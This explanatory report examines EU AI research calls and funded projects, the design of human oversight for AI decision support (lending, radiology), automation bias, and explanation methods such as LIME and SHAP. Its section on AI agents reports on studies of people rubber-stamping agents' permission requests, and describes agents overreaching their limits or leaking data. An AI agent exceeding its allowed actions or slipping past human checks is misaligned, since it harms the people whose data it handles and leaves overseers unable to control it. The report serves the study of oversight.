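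The wording of a call for proposals shapes what a consortium has to prove. If the Commission asks for an explanation tool and a demonstration, a team that delivers both has met its obligations, even if no loan officer ever uses the tool to catch an error.

Funding and completing these projects takes years. Bids for one of the calls below were due on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. TANGO, one of the winning projects, started in October 2023 and runs until September 2027, according to the *TANGO* page of FBK, a research foundation in Trento and one of the project's partners.

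### Two calls compared

The 2022 call was "AI for human empowerment" (HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02-01), and "Explainable and Robust AI" (HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02) followed two years later. The Commission's text for each call is on the CORDIS page of the same name. The budgets and numbers of bids come from the pages of the same names published by Ideal-ist, a network of the national contact points that advise applicants.

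| | AI for human empowerment (2022) | Explainable and Robust AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €16 million | €15 million |
| Bids | 115 | 131 |
| Explanation | Better transparency for users, including explainability | An account of how the system reached its conclusion that is meaningful to the user |
| Verifiable performance | Expected performance that someone can guarantee or verify, with confidence levels | Known verifiability and reproducibility, and a signal when the system reaches its limits |
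| User involvement | Consider design and evaluation with users; spend part of the project on engaging citizens | Expertise from the relevant sectors and, where appropriate, from the social sciences |
| Trust | Improve perceived trust and fairness | Make the system itself trustworthy |

In one phrase of the 2022 call, the Commission came close to asking for evidence about supervision. Consortia had to choose between two objectives, one of which was trustworthy decision support. For that objective, the Commission wanted validation to also cover "the quality of the decision of the AI supported socio-technical system". In the loan case, that means testing the officer and the software together.

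The rest of the 2022 text is less strict. Evaluation with users "should also be considered", and the Commission repeatedly gives acceptance as a reason to improve how people and AI interact. But people can become more accepting of a system without relying on it appropriately. If a new screen raises the share of recommendations that loan officers follow from 80% to 95%, acceptance has risen, but the effect on lending depends on how many of the extra recommendations were wrong.

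By 2024 the emphasis had moved from how people and AI work together to the AI itself. The Commission acknowledged that current explainable AI methods normally cannot explain why generative AI produces a given output. It asked for systems that keep working outside ideal conditions and recognise when those conditions no longer hold. This could help a supervisor, because an officer who learns that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data knows which file to review first. But the Commission did not explicitly ask for tests with users, so a team could decide for itself that its explanations were "meaningful". The Commission also allowed an "acceptable" loss of accuracy in exchange for explainability and robustness, without specifying how much was acceptable or to whom.

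Of the 131 bids for the 2024 funding, 92 passed the quality threshold. The funding requested in those 92 bids totalled €673 million, about 45 times the budget. The Commission selected three, and the cut-off was the maximum score of 15 points.

The Commission had once planned to spend twice as much. It cancelled an earlier €30 million version of the *Explainable and Robust AI* topic in November 2023, along with two other topics, according to a notice from Ideal-ist. One of those two, on collaborative AI, required "quantitatively proven improvement" in how people and machines work together, according to the text on CORDIS. The Commission withdrew that topic before anyone could bid, and no other call discussed here has such a firm requirement to measure collaboration.

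### What the current calls ask

The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) still has "human-centric" in one of its headings. According to *Destination 3*, a briefing on the Slovenian government's website, that heading covers only two topics for 2026, both on virtual worlds and "Web 4.0". Most of the AI research now comes under "open strategic autonomy". That heading includes €38 million for AI agents, and the briefing lists greater autonomy, robustness and reliability as the expected outcomes, but not supervision. A €25 million robotics topic does call for a "human-centric approach", but without further detail.

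The funding call closest to this subject is for factories. Ideal-ist's *New approaches for Human/AI collaboration for the workforce of the future* page gives a budget of €30 million for about five projects and a deadline of 2 February 2027. Bidders must work on at least two of three topics: capturing and passing on expert knowledge, teamwork between workers and AI, and interfaces that adapt to people's abilities and cultures. The Commission expects a business case and wants all workers to be able to use the systems safely and effectively. Evaluators will read the first-stage bids without knowing who wrote them, and the selection will be partly random.

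The text does not require projects to test whether workers notice when the AI is wrong, but a consortium can offer to do so. It could put a few incorrect assembly instructions into a trial and count how many the workers stop. This would cost little compared with building the system.

### Four projects, and what they have measured

HumanE-AI-Net, a Horizon 2020 network that ran from September 2020 to August 2024, brought AI researchers together with specialists in human-computer interaction, social science and law. Its coordinator, Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wanted AI to work like a "cognitive exoskeleton" that strengthens what people can already do. Much of the work was done in micro-projects, in which two or more partners spent one to four months on a paper, a data set or a demonstration. In its first 18 months, the network started nearly 70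 micro-projects and produced 82 publications, according to its progress report on CORDIS.

One micro-project built an augmented reality system that shows pancreatic surgeons images of the tumour and surrounding tissue in their glasses while they operate. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* presents it as a practical success. The article gives no figures on whether surgeons removed tumours more completely or noticed when an image was misleading.

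The network also widened the meaning of trustworthiness. Its progress report favours systems that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting" over systems that only meet a technical specification. This makes some sense, because meeting a specification doesn't help someone who can't interpret the output. But people can feel they understand a system when they don't, as the loan officer might when she reads "short employment history".

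TANGO, which has about €7 million from the 2022 call, is directly relevant to the bank because it promised to test its methods on lending decisions, with both loan officers and applicants. The other three test settings are support for women during and after pregnancy, decisions by surgical teams during operations, and the allocation of public funds. According to CORDIS's *Human-centric AI decision support systems*, the researchers want to develop a theory of how people and machines understand each other, and then build AI that works out what information a particular person needs. A surgeon and a patient would get different explanations, and each could respond.

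By March 2025 the TANGO team had drafted the theory, produced first versions of its algorithms and defined the architecture of its software. It was still designing the four case studies, according to CORDIS's progress report, *It takes two to tango*. There was therefore no evidence yet that TANGO helps the loan officers in the plan lend any better. The team wants systems that can explain and "defend" their decisions in conversation. A good defence would help an officer when the system is right to refuse a loan, but it could also lead her not to check a wrong refusal.

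The TRUST-AI team wanted models that people could read directly, which it called "explainable by design" in CORDIS's *Building solutions together with artificial intelligence*. Many other explanation tools leave a black-box model as it is and add an approximate account of each output. TRUST-AI's main technique was genetic programming, in which software starts with many candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit the data best, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. The researchers also favoured short formulas, and the interface let users adjust a formula by hand.

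A lending model of this kind might divide the money an applicant has left each month by the monthly repayment. An officer could read this formula and recalculate the result with figures from the applicant's payslips. She would still have to check the payslips, because a readable formula can contain out-of-date figures.

The TRUST-AI team worked on the treatment of paraganglioma (a rare tumour), logistics for online shops and energy consumption in buildings. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which runs to September 2022, describes a prototype that several users had evaluated and "promising results" in each case. The deliverables listed on CORDIS include validation of the tumour models by medical experts, similar checks by retail and energy practitioners, and qualitative studies of how to present an explanation. Such checks can establish whether a model makes sense to a specialist,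 but the report has no figures on whether doctors choose better treatments with it. The grant ran until March 2025, according to GSI's *TRUST-AI* page.

HaDEA, the EU agency that funds and manages the projects, includes HumAIne among the six in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). HumAIne was also funded under the 2022 call and was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to IRCAI's *HUMAINE* page. It combines several techniques in one platform, including active learning, in which the system brings in a person when its uncertainty is high.

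This uses a supervisor's time efficiently, but it depends on the system assigning low confidence to the right cases. It could miss the couple's loan application. Eight months in a job is an ordinary entry in a credit file, so a model could assign high confidence to the refusal and never refer it to anyone.

By March 2025, the HumAIne team had carried out a first validation of six pilots in manufacturing, smart cities, healthcare, ticketing and energy. CORDIS's progress report, *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations*, mentions "valuable insights" but gives no outcome figures. HaDEA lists three test areas, including precision farming, which the report does not mention. An assessment of the project would need to establish which pilots took place and what each one measured.

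### How to judge a project's claim to be human-centric

A funder reviewing a proposal, or a bank assessing a supplier that mentions an EU grant, can usually tell evidence from intention by asking four questions.

1. Did real users test it? For a lending tool this means loan officers, working on realistic files in a realistic amount of time. Students can reveal a confusing screen, but they don't have an officer's experience or workload. People who helped to design a tool in workshops have not thereby tested it.
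2. Was there a comparison group? If officers with the new explanations make good decisions, they might have made the same decisions without them. The study needs similar officers, or the same ones on similar files, working without the feature.
3. Did the researchers measure decisions, or only satisfaction? Officers may like an explanation, trust it and want to keep it while approving the same bad loans as before.
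4. Did the AI give some wrong outputs? If all 40 recommendations in a trial are correct, an officer who clicks "accept" 40 times without reading gets a perfect score.

In early research by the TANGO project, people tended to trust an AI's decisions more when they perceived them as deliberate. CORDIS summarises the studies in one sentence, which calls the participants "human partners", so it is unclear whether any were loan officers or surgeons. The finding implies a comparison between decisions that seemed more and less deliberate, but the summary gives no figures for the size of the difference. It covers trust but not the quality of decisions, and doesn't mention wrong outputs.

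The finding is still useful, partly as a warning. If the software company added a ten-second pause and the words "weighing the evidence" before each recommendation, loan officers might well trust the recommendation more, even though the score would be the same. Researchers could test this in TANGO's lending case with 40 files, 10 of them with wrong recommendations, by adding the pause to half of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones. If the pause made officers accept more of the wrong recommendations, a bank would want to remove it, however much the officers liked it.

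Other studies from these projects look at different outcomes. *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024), which TRUST-AI funded, is a survey across several fields. Surveys can show what people want from an explanation, but people can want things that don't help them catch errors. fortiss' *HumaneAI* page lists a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues among HumanE-AI-Net's publications. It is about how mental workload and explanations affect appropriate reliance, and it uses EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Appropriate reliance is a better outcome for the bank's purposes, because measuring it requires an AI that is sometimes wrong. The bank would then need to check who took part and how closely the task resembled lending.

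### Useful research or a useful label?

Besides finished products, the case for the programmes rests on research that software companies have little reason to fund, such as paying lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists to spend months on a problem and then publish the results. HumanE-AI-Net funded many such collaborations. It also helped start an annual conference on hybrid human-AI work, first held in 2022, with a fourth edition scheduled for June 2025. AI4Europe's *AI Research in Europe* describes a public platform where projects are expected to share their results so that others can reuse them.

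Shared methods could be even more useful, because results would be easier to compare if several projects used the same measures. FAITH, another project on HaDEA's list, has produced a framework with over 50 metrics and indicators of trustworthiness, and had started pilots in seven fields by June 2025, according to CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*. With so many metrics, the one that matters can be overlooked, so a bank using such a framework should check that it includes errors caught by supervisors.

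Some projects do involve users, though the reported totals make it hard to judge how much. THEMIS 5.0, which develops tools for assessing AI in healthcare, ports and the media, held workshops and tried out chatbot prototypes with users. Its progress report on CORDIS, *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, gives the number of participants as over 270 in one passage and 188 in another. Either number would represent serious consultation, but participant counts don't show whether the resulting tools improve anyone's decisions.

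One criticism is that "human-centric" is a funding label that helps applicants win money without committing them to a result. Some evidence supports this. The partners in HumanE-AI-Net wanted to develop "a truly Human Centric brand of European AI", according to the fortiss page. The current work programme uses the term as a heading for virtual worlds. HaDEA's six trustworthy-AI projects include one on modelling physical systems such as turbulence and weather, which may be excellent science but has little to do with supervising decisions about people. When a bid needs full marks to win, applicants have a strong incentive to repeat the Commission's vocabulary.

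Both calls asked projects to reach technology readiness level 4 or 5, on a scale where 9 means a system proven in normal operation. At level 4, a technology works in the laboratory, and at level 5 it works in a realistic setting. A project can therefore do everything the Commission asked and finish before any bank uses its software. It would be unfair to expect such a project to show that supervision has improved across Europe, and wrong to cite it as proof that supervision works.

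It is harder to tell whether the programmes as a whole have improved supervision or trust than whether they ran properly. The observers' report on the 2024 call, which Ideal-ist reproduces, rates the selection process "very good", but it covers only how the Commission chose the projects. CORDIS's *Beyond the horizon* includes a call for a "reality check" on what AI already in use in Europe can and cannot do, but this does not address the effect of EU grants. An evaluation of the grants would need comparable outcomes from many projects, and the progress reports from TANGO, HumAIne and FAITH contain no figures on decision quality that an evaluator could combine.

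The calls are partly responsible for that. In both 2022 and 2024, the Commission required indicators and benchmarks but let each consortium choose its own. The Commission could require every decision-support project to report how many wrong outputs users catch with and without the new system. It should set this requirement before the grant agreement is signed, because the agreement fixes what a team must deliver.

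## Choosing who supervises and what they can change

Article 26 of the AI Act lets the bank decide how to organise its supervision, and those decisions determine which errors anyone can catch. An officer who reviews one application at a time may find the couple's outdated employment record. She won't notice that the system refuses people from one district twice as often as similar people elsewhere, because that pattern only shows up across hundreds of files. An analyst with a monthly chart can see the pattern but would miss the outdated record, because she never sees the couple's payslips.

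The bank should therefore decide what harm it wants to prevent before it decides who watches, when, with what information and what power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for these choices in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a given task, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that measure, a bank with ten trained supervisors has achieved nothing if it wrongly refuses as many people as before.

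The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer includes the lending decision, the software, the staff who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch that work, along with their own tools and rules. One person can belong to both. The loan officer is doing the task when she uses the score to reach a decision, and oversight when she checks whether the score is right. If her manager rewards her for the number of files she closes, the two roles conflict.

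### Who watches, and when: the head-scan example

Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to look for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. The hospital wants to avoid missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. The table groups the people in this example, and one from elsewhere in the paper, by the framework's three kinds of oversight.

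| Oversight | Who watches | What they look at | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | One patient's image and the AI's output | The output and that patient's report |
| Systemic | The clinical safety officer, a governance committee and the developer | Trends in missed bleeds and false alarms | Which patients the hospital uses the tool for, and the model itself |
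| Compliance | A compliance officer | Patient reports, compared with legal and contractual duties | Whether the developer must retrain the model |

Suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist sees the bleed, judges that relying on the score would endanger the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. This protects that patient, but the tool will make the same mistake again, perhaps when a more tired colleague is reading the scan, so the radiologist also reports the case. If the safety officer finds several similar misses, the governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

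If only the radiologist supervised the AI, a hospital would keep correcting the same error one patient at a time. It might learn of a missed bleed only after the patient had gone home if the safety officer were the sole supervisor. The bank has the same problem if its override button changes the decision on one loan without alerting anyone that the employment data is out of date.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the tool can't process a blurred scan and the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection means the radiologist notices a wrong output that the tool presented as normal. Synergy means the radiologist and the tool do better together than either does alone, which requires appropriate reliance.

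Even a handover requires someone or something to recognise when it is needed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined common beliefs about supervision in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of the assumptions it identified as flawed is that a system will pass unusual cases to a human. A system can be highly uncertain and still carry on if nobody has built in a mechanism for deferring. A bank that plans only for handovers could also miss an error the system made with high confidence, such as the one in the couple's file.

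### Four conditions, and how each one fails

Once the bank has chosen its supervisors, it has to make sure they can prevent harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

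Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options" because the person seems able to influence the system but can't make a relevant difference.

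A supervisor who can override a system can make things worse if they have bad information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

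Gaube and colleagues break access to the facts into three questions, which the bank can use to check its own screen. The first is whether the information is available, so that the officer can see the date of each employment record. The second is whether she will detect it, which is less likely if the date is three clicks away in small print. The third is whether she can interpret it, which here means knowing that a short job history sometimes reflects an old record.

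Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction prevented timely action and that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was watching the road. Sterz and colleagues argue that a job can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, in which case hiring someone more conscientious may not solve the problem. The EDPS report repeats the four conditions but replaces self-control with the authority to override, so it leaves out this point about attention.

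Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how supervisors can lack "fitting intentions". Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and the authorities sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper check because internal targets favoured volume over accuracy. These intentions came from management rather than from the staff's personal character, so replacing the staff would have changed little.

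Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If the bank denies an officer the power, the facts or the time to concentrate, it can't fairly hold her responsible for a bad refusal. Supervisors seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

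Vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" weaken the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness, arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. That is reasonable, but the vagueness makes the conditions more useful for finding out why supervision fails than for proving that it succeeds.

### Staffing the role

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its report into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but a bank or hospital can also borrow from it. It does not test legal compliance. Each measure is easier to understand alongside the failure it is meant to prevent.

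The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault. Without it, an officer who finds three outdated employment records can only correct those three files while the software keeps making the same error in other cases. The EDPS adds that operators must not risk reprisals. People hesitate to override a system partly because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after each override may also let a doubtful output stand to avoid the paperwork. The bank could reduce this bias by also asking for written reasons for a random selection of acceptances.

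A maximum workload per shift prevents review in name only. The EDPS gives no figure, so the bank has to work one out. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and an officer has seven hours, she can check 35 files. If her manager gives her 120, she has three and a half minutes for each. The EDPS also advises against giving operators other tasks while they supervise, and recommends breaks for those who make high-stakes decisions.

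In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often responded to this overload by trying to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. They also wanted a clear role and colleagues to consult. These findings come from four design workshops, so they are better evidence of what supervisors find bearable than of how many errors each approach catches.

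Training on known failures is meant to stop supervisors from assuming that the system is right. The EDPS recommends exercises based on real failures, and a review of the whole oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. According to the EDPS report, experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. However, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. The bank should train its officers, but it shouldn't treat a completed course as proof that they catch errors.

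A second reviewer protects against one person's mistake or prejudice. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to check independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. If the reviewers work in sequence, the second sees the first one's conclusion and may adopt it. If they work in parallel, neither knows what the other decided, which costs more but produces two independent opinions. Even then, each may count on the other to be careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated supervisors, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

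Finally, someone who only reviews an AI's conclusions may lose the ability to reach her own, and then has nothing to compare the AI's with. The EDPS suggests testing operators periodically without the system's help. A test only reveals the loss, so the bank would also have to schedule regular practice, for example by having each officer decide a few files a week before seeing any score.

### Supervision as an excuse

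A more basic objection is that requiring supervision may do harm, even if a bank adopts all of these measures. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what those policies require. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

Officials worry that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, so they require that a human be able to overrule it. This reassures them, and the tool goes into use. But if the human rarely overrules it in the right cases, the tool is as flawed as before and now gets less scrutiny.

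Green's main example is Loomis, a case the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory. If the scores don't affect sentences, judges have no reason to use them, and if they do affect sentences, the court's worries about errors and due process remain.

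Supervision can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The system's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds that the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use such a system, bore more of the responsibility.

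Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running. In the loan case, the software company can point out that the bank had an override, and the bank can point out that an officer clicked "accept".

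*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". It compares use of the phrase to greenwashing, because the phrase makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. Companies may use it in the hope of escaping the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The EU's own research programme helped fund the paper through TANGO, the project that plans to test its methods on lending.

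Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect that person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. Their suspicion is reasonable, since they cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where they see no evident effect, they call the claim of human involvement likely humanwashing. That goes a little too far, because the supplier may never have measured the effect. A bank should still refuse to pay extra for a safeguard without evidence that it works.

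Defenders of supervision can reply that it should be only one of several safeguards. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of risk management, and the EDPS says it should not be regarded as a "silver bullet". A radiologist who catches some of the bleeds the tool misses is worth having if the hospital has also tested the tool properly. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify errors by automated systems, but describe the research overall as mixed.

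Green allows for this reply, since he doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised and calls it an open question how far better design could improve human oversight. His alternative is institutional oversight, which would require a public agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed human checks work. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. The EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into operation.

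The two sides mainly disagree about whether organisations will test their models less once they have appointed a supervisor. The bank can check its own testing by asking whether it would publicly defend the model's error rate if the supervisor corrected nothing.

Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his evidence also applies mostly to real-time oversight and less to the analyst with the monthly chart. As for blame, the EDPS wants organisations to look for root causes after a failure. When an officer misses an error, the bank should first ask why she had so many files and such poor information, and then why she didn't stop it.

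### When nobody can read every output

So far the supervisor has faced one recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, email and databases. If the bank used an agent to prepare its loan files, the agent would open payslips, query a credit agency, update records and write to applicants. It might take 40 steps before anyone saw a finished file. The bank could require an officer to approve each step, but evidence from software developers, who already work this way, suggests that she would soon approve steps without reading them.

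Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when an agent asks for permission to act. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third admitted to having become less careful over time. The paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request get little practice at refusing.

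Checking the finished work does not replace checking the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who reviews code carefully can therefore still miss an agent reading a file of passwords, which leaves no trace in the code. Similarly, the bank's loan file could be in order even if the agent had emailed the couple's payslips to the wrong address.

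Developers who knew of the dangers did not review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and can't show what caused the difference. Still, the result gives reason to doubt any policy that relies on making supervisors aware of automation bias, as part of Article 14 does.

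People do intend to check an AI's answers. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly engineering students, saw an AI's answers to questions about short videos and said after each one how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its output in 59% of cases, and to delegate fully in 12%. They more often chose verification even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating. But these were intentions stated after seven short tasks, whereas the developers were describing habits formed over months of work with deadlines.

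If approving each step fails, people have to supervise agents at other points. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and that organisations may need to build in limits before deployment. For example, the bank could let its loan agent access payslips and draft letters, but block it from changing credit records or sending refusals. It could also hold every outgoing letter for a day so that an officer can recall it. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

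Setting limits in advance does not always work better, though. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote rules beforehand. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. One likely reason is that people set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the work, and humans explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The bank therefore needs rules set to "never" for the actions it fears most, and it should enforce them in the software instead of leaving each officer to write her own.

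Sampling covers the decisions that the limits allow. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of logged decisions as an example sampling rate and calls for a mix of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Suppose a fault affects 20 applicants. A random 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, so the bank will probably have an opportunity to find the fault. But on average the sample will include only two of the 20, and the bank will have to search for the rest. Sampling also happens after the decision, so a refusal letter may already have gone out. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more cases where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low.

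Alerts can bring a person in sooner, for instance when the agent tries to contact someone outside the bank or opens far more files than usual. The bank has to set the alert threshold high enough that officers don't dismiss alerts as readily as developers dismiss permission requests, but low enough that they learn of a problem before it causes damage. Reviewing results in aggregate helps to set the threshold and reveals patterns that no single alert can, such as a rise in refusals for one group of applicants or an officer who approves every request within two seconds.

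Supervising agents still requires people with time to do it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. A bank that cuts its lending staff because the agent is fast may be cutting the people who would have noticed the agent's mistakes. Supervision also requires records of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

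## Choosing explanations and knowing what they do for decisions

A loan officer with the time and authority to overrule the system still has to work out when to do so. The software company can help by putting an explanation next to each recommendation, but different types of explanation answer different questions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts the common types by the question a user might ask. The table follows its categories for feature weights, counterfactuals and similar cases, and adds two other types that a bank may come across.

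| Explanation | Question it answers | What the officer might see in the couple's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights (LIME, Shapley values) | Which facts moved the score, and by how much? | "Short employment history: −0.20" |
| Counterfactual | What would have led to a different result? | "With two years in the current job, the recommendation would have been 'grant'" |
| Similar cases | Which earlier cases look like this one? | Three past applicants with comparable files |
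| Inherently interpretable model | How does the model reach any of its results? | The whole scoring rule, on one page |
| Text from a language model | How would someone put the reasons in words? | A paragraph about job stability and debt |

Feature weights, counterfactuals and similar cases usually come from post hoc methods, which use extra software to examine a finished model from outside. An inherently interpretable model, such as one of TRUST-AI's short formulas, does not need this software.

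### LIME, step by step

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Their own examples are texts and images. Adapted to a loan file, the method could run like this:

1. The software breaks the file into pieces a person can understand, such as income, existing debt and time in the current job.
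2. It makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies. Each copy keeps a random selection of the couple's real entries and has typical values in place of the rest. (With a text, the software just deletes words.)
3. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real file, so a copy with one altered entry counts for more than a copy with ten.
5. It selects a few pieces, perhaps five, and fits a simple sum of their effects to the recorded scores, with the close copies counting most.
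6. It shows the officer the effects in that sum.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the bank's model and π measures closeness to the couple's file. L measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near that file, and Ω penalises complexity, which keeps the list of reasons short.

The method works because a small piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a simple sum can approximate a complicated model close to one case. The same sum may be badly wrong about other applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply even near the couple's file, there may be no simple sum that explains it faithfully. The software can estimate how well the sum fits, and the bank should ask to see that estimate.

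*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling of random copies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Two runs on the same file could put different reasons at the top, and an officer who sees only one run would not know. The bank can check how often this happens with little effort by running LIME ten times on each of 50 files.

### A Shapley value worked out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on these values that treats the facts in a file as the players and the model's score as the gain.

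Suppose a loan model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and uses only two facts.

| Information supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Credit history | 0.40 |
| Income and credit history | 0.70 |

The two facts together raise the score by 0.40, but each fact's share depends on which is added first. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and history adds another 0.20. If history comes first, it adds 0.10 and income adds 0.30. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25 for income and (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15 for history. These add up to the full 0.40.

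Income alone would add 0.20 and history alone would add 0.10, a total of 0.30. The other 0.10 appears only when the model has both facts, perhaps because a good income counts for more in someone who has always paid her bills. The method splits this extra 0.10 equally between the two.

For a model with *n* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

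The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to S. With two facts, each share is one half. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the result.

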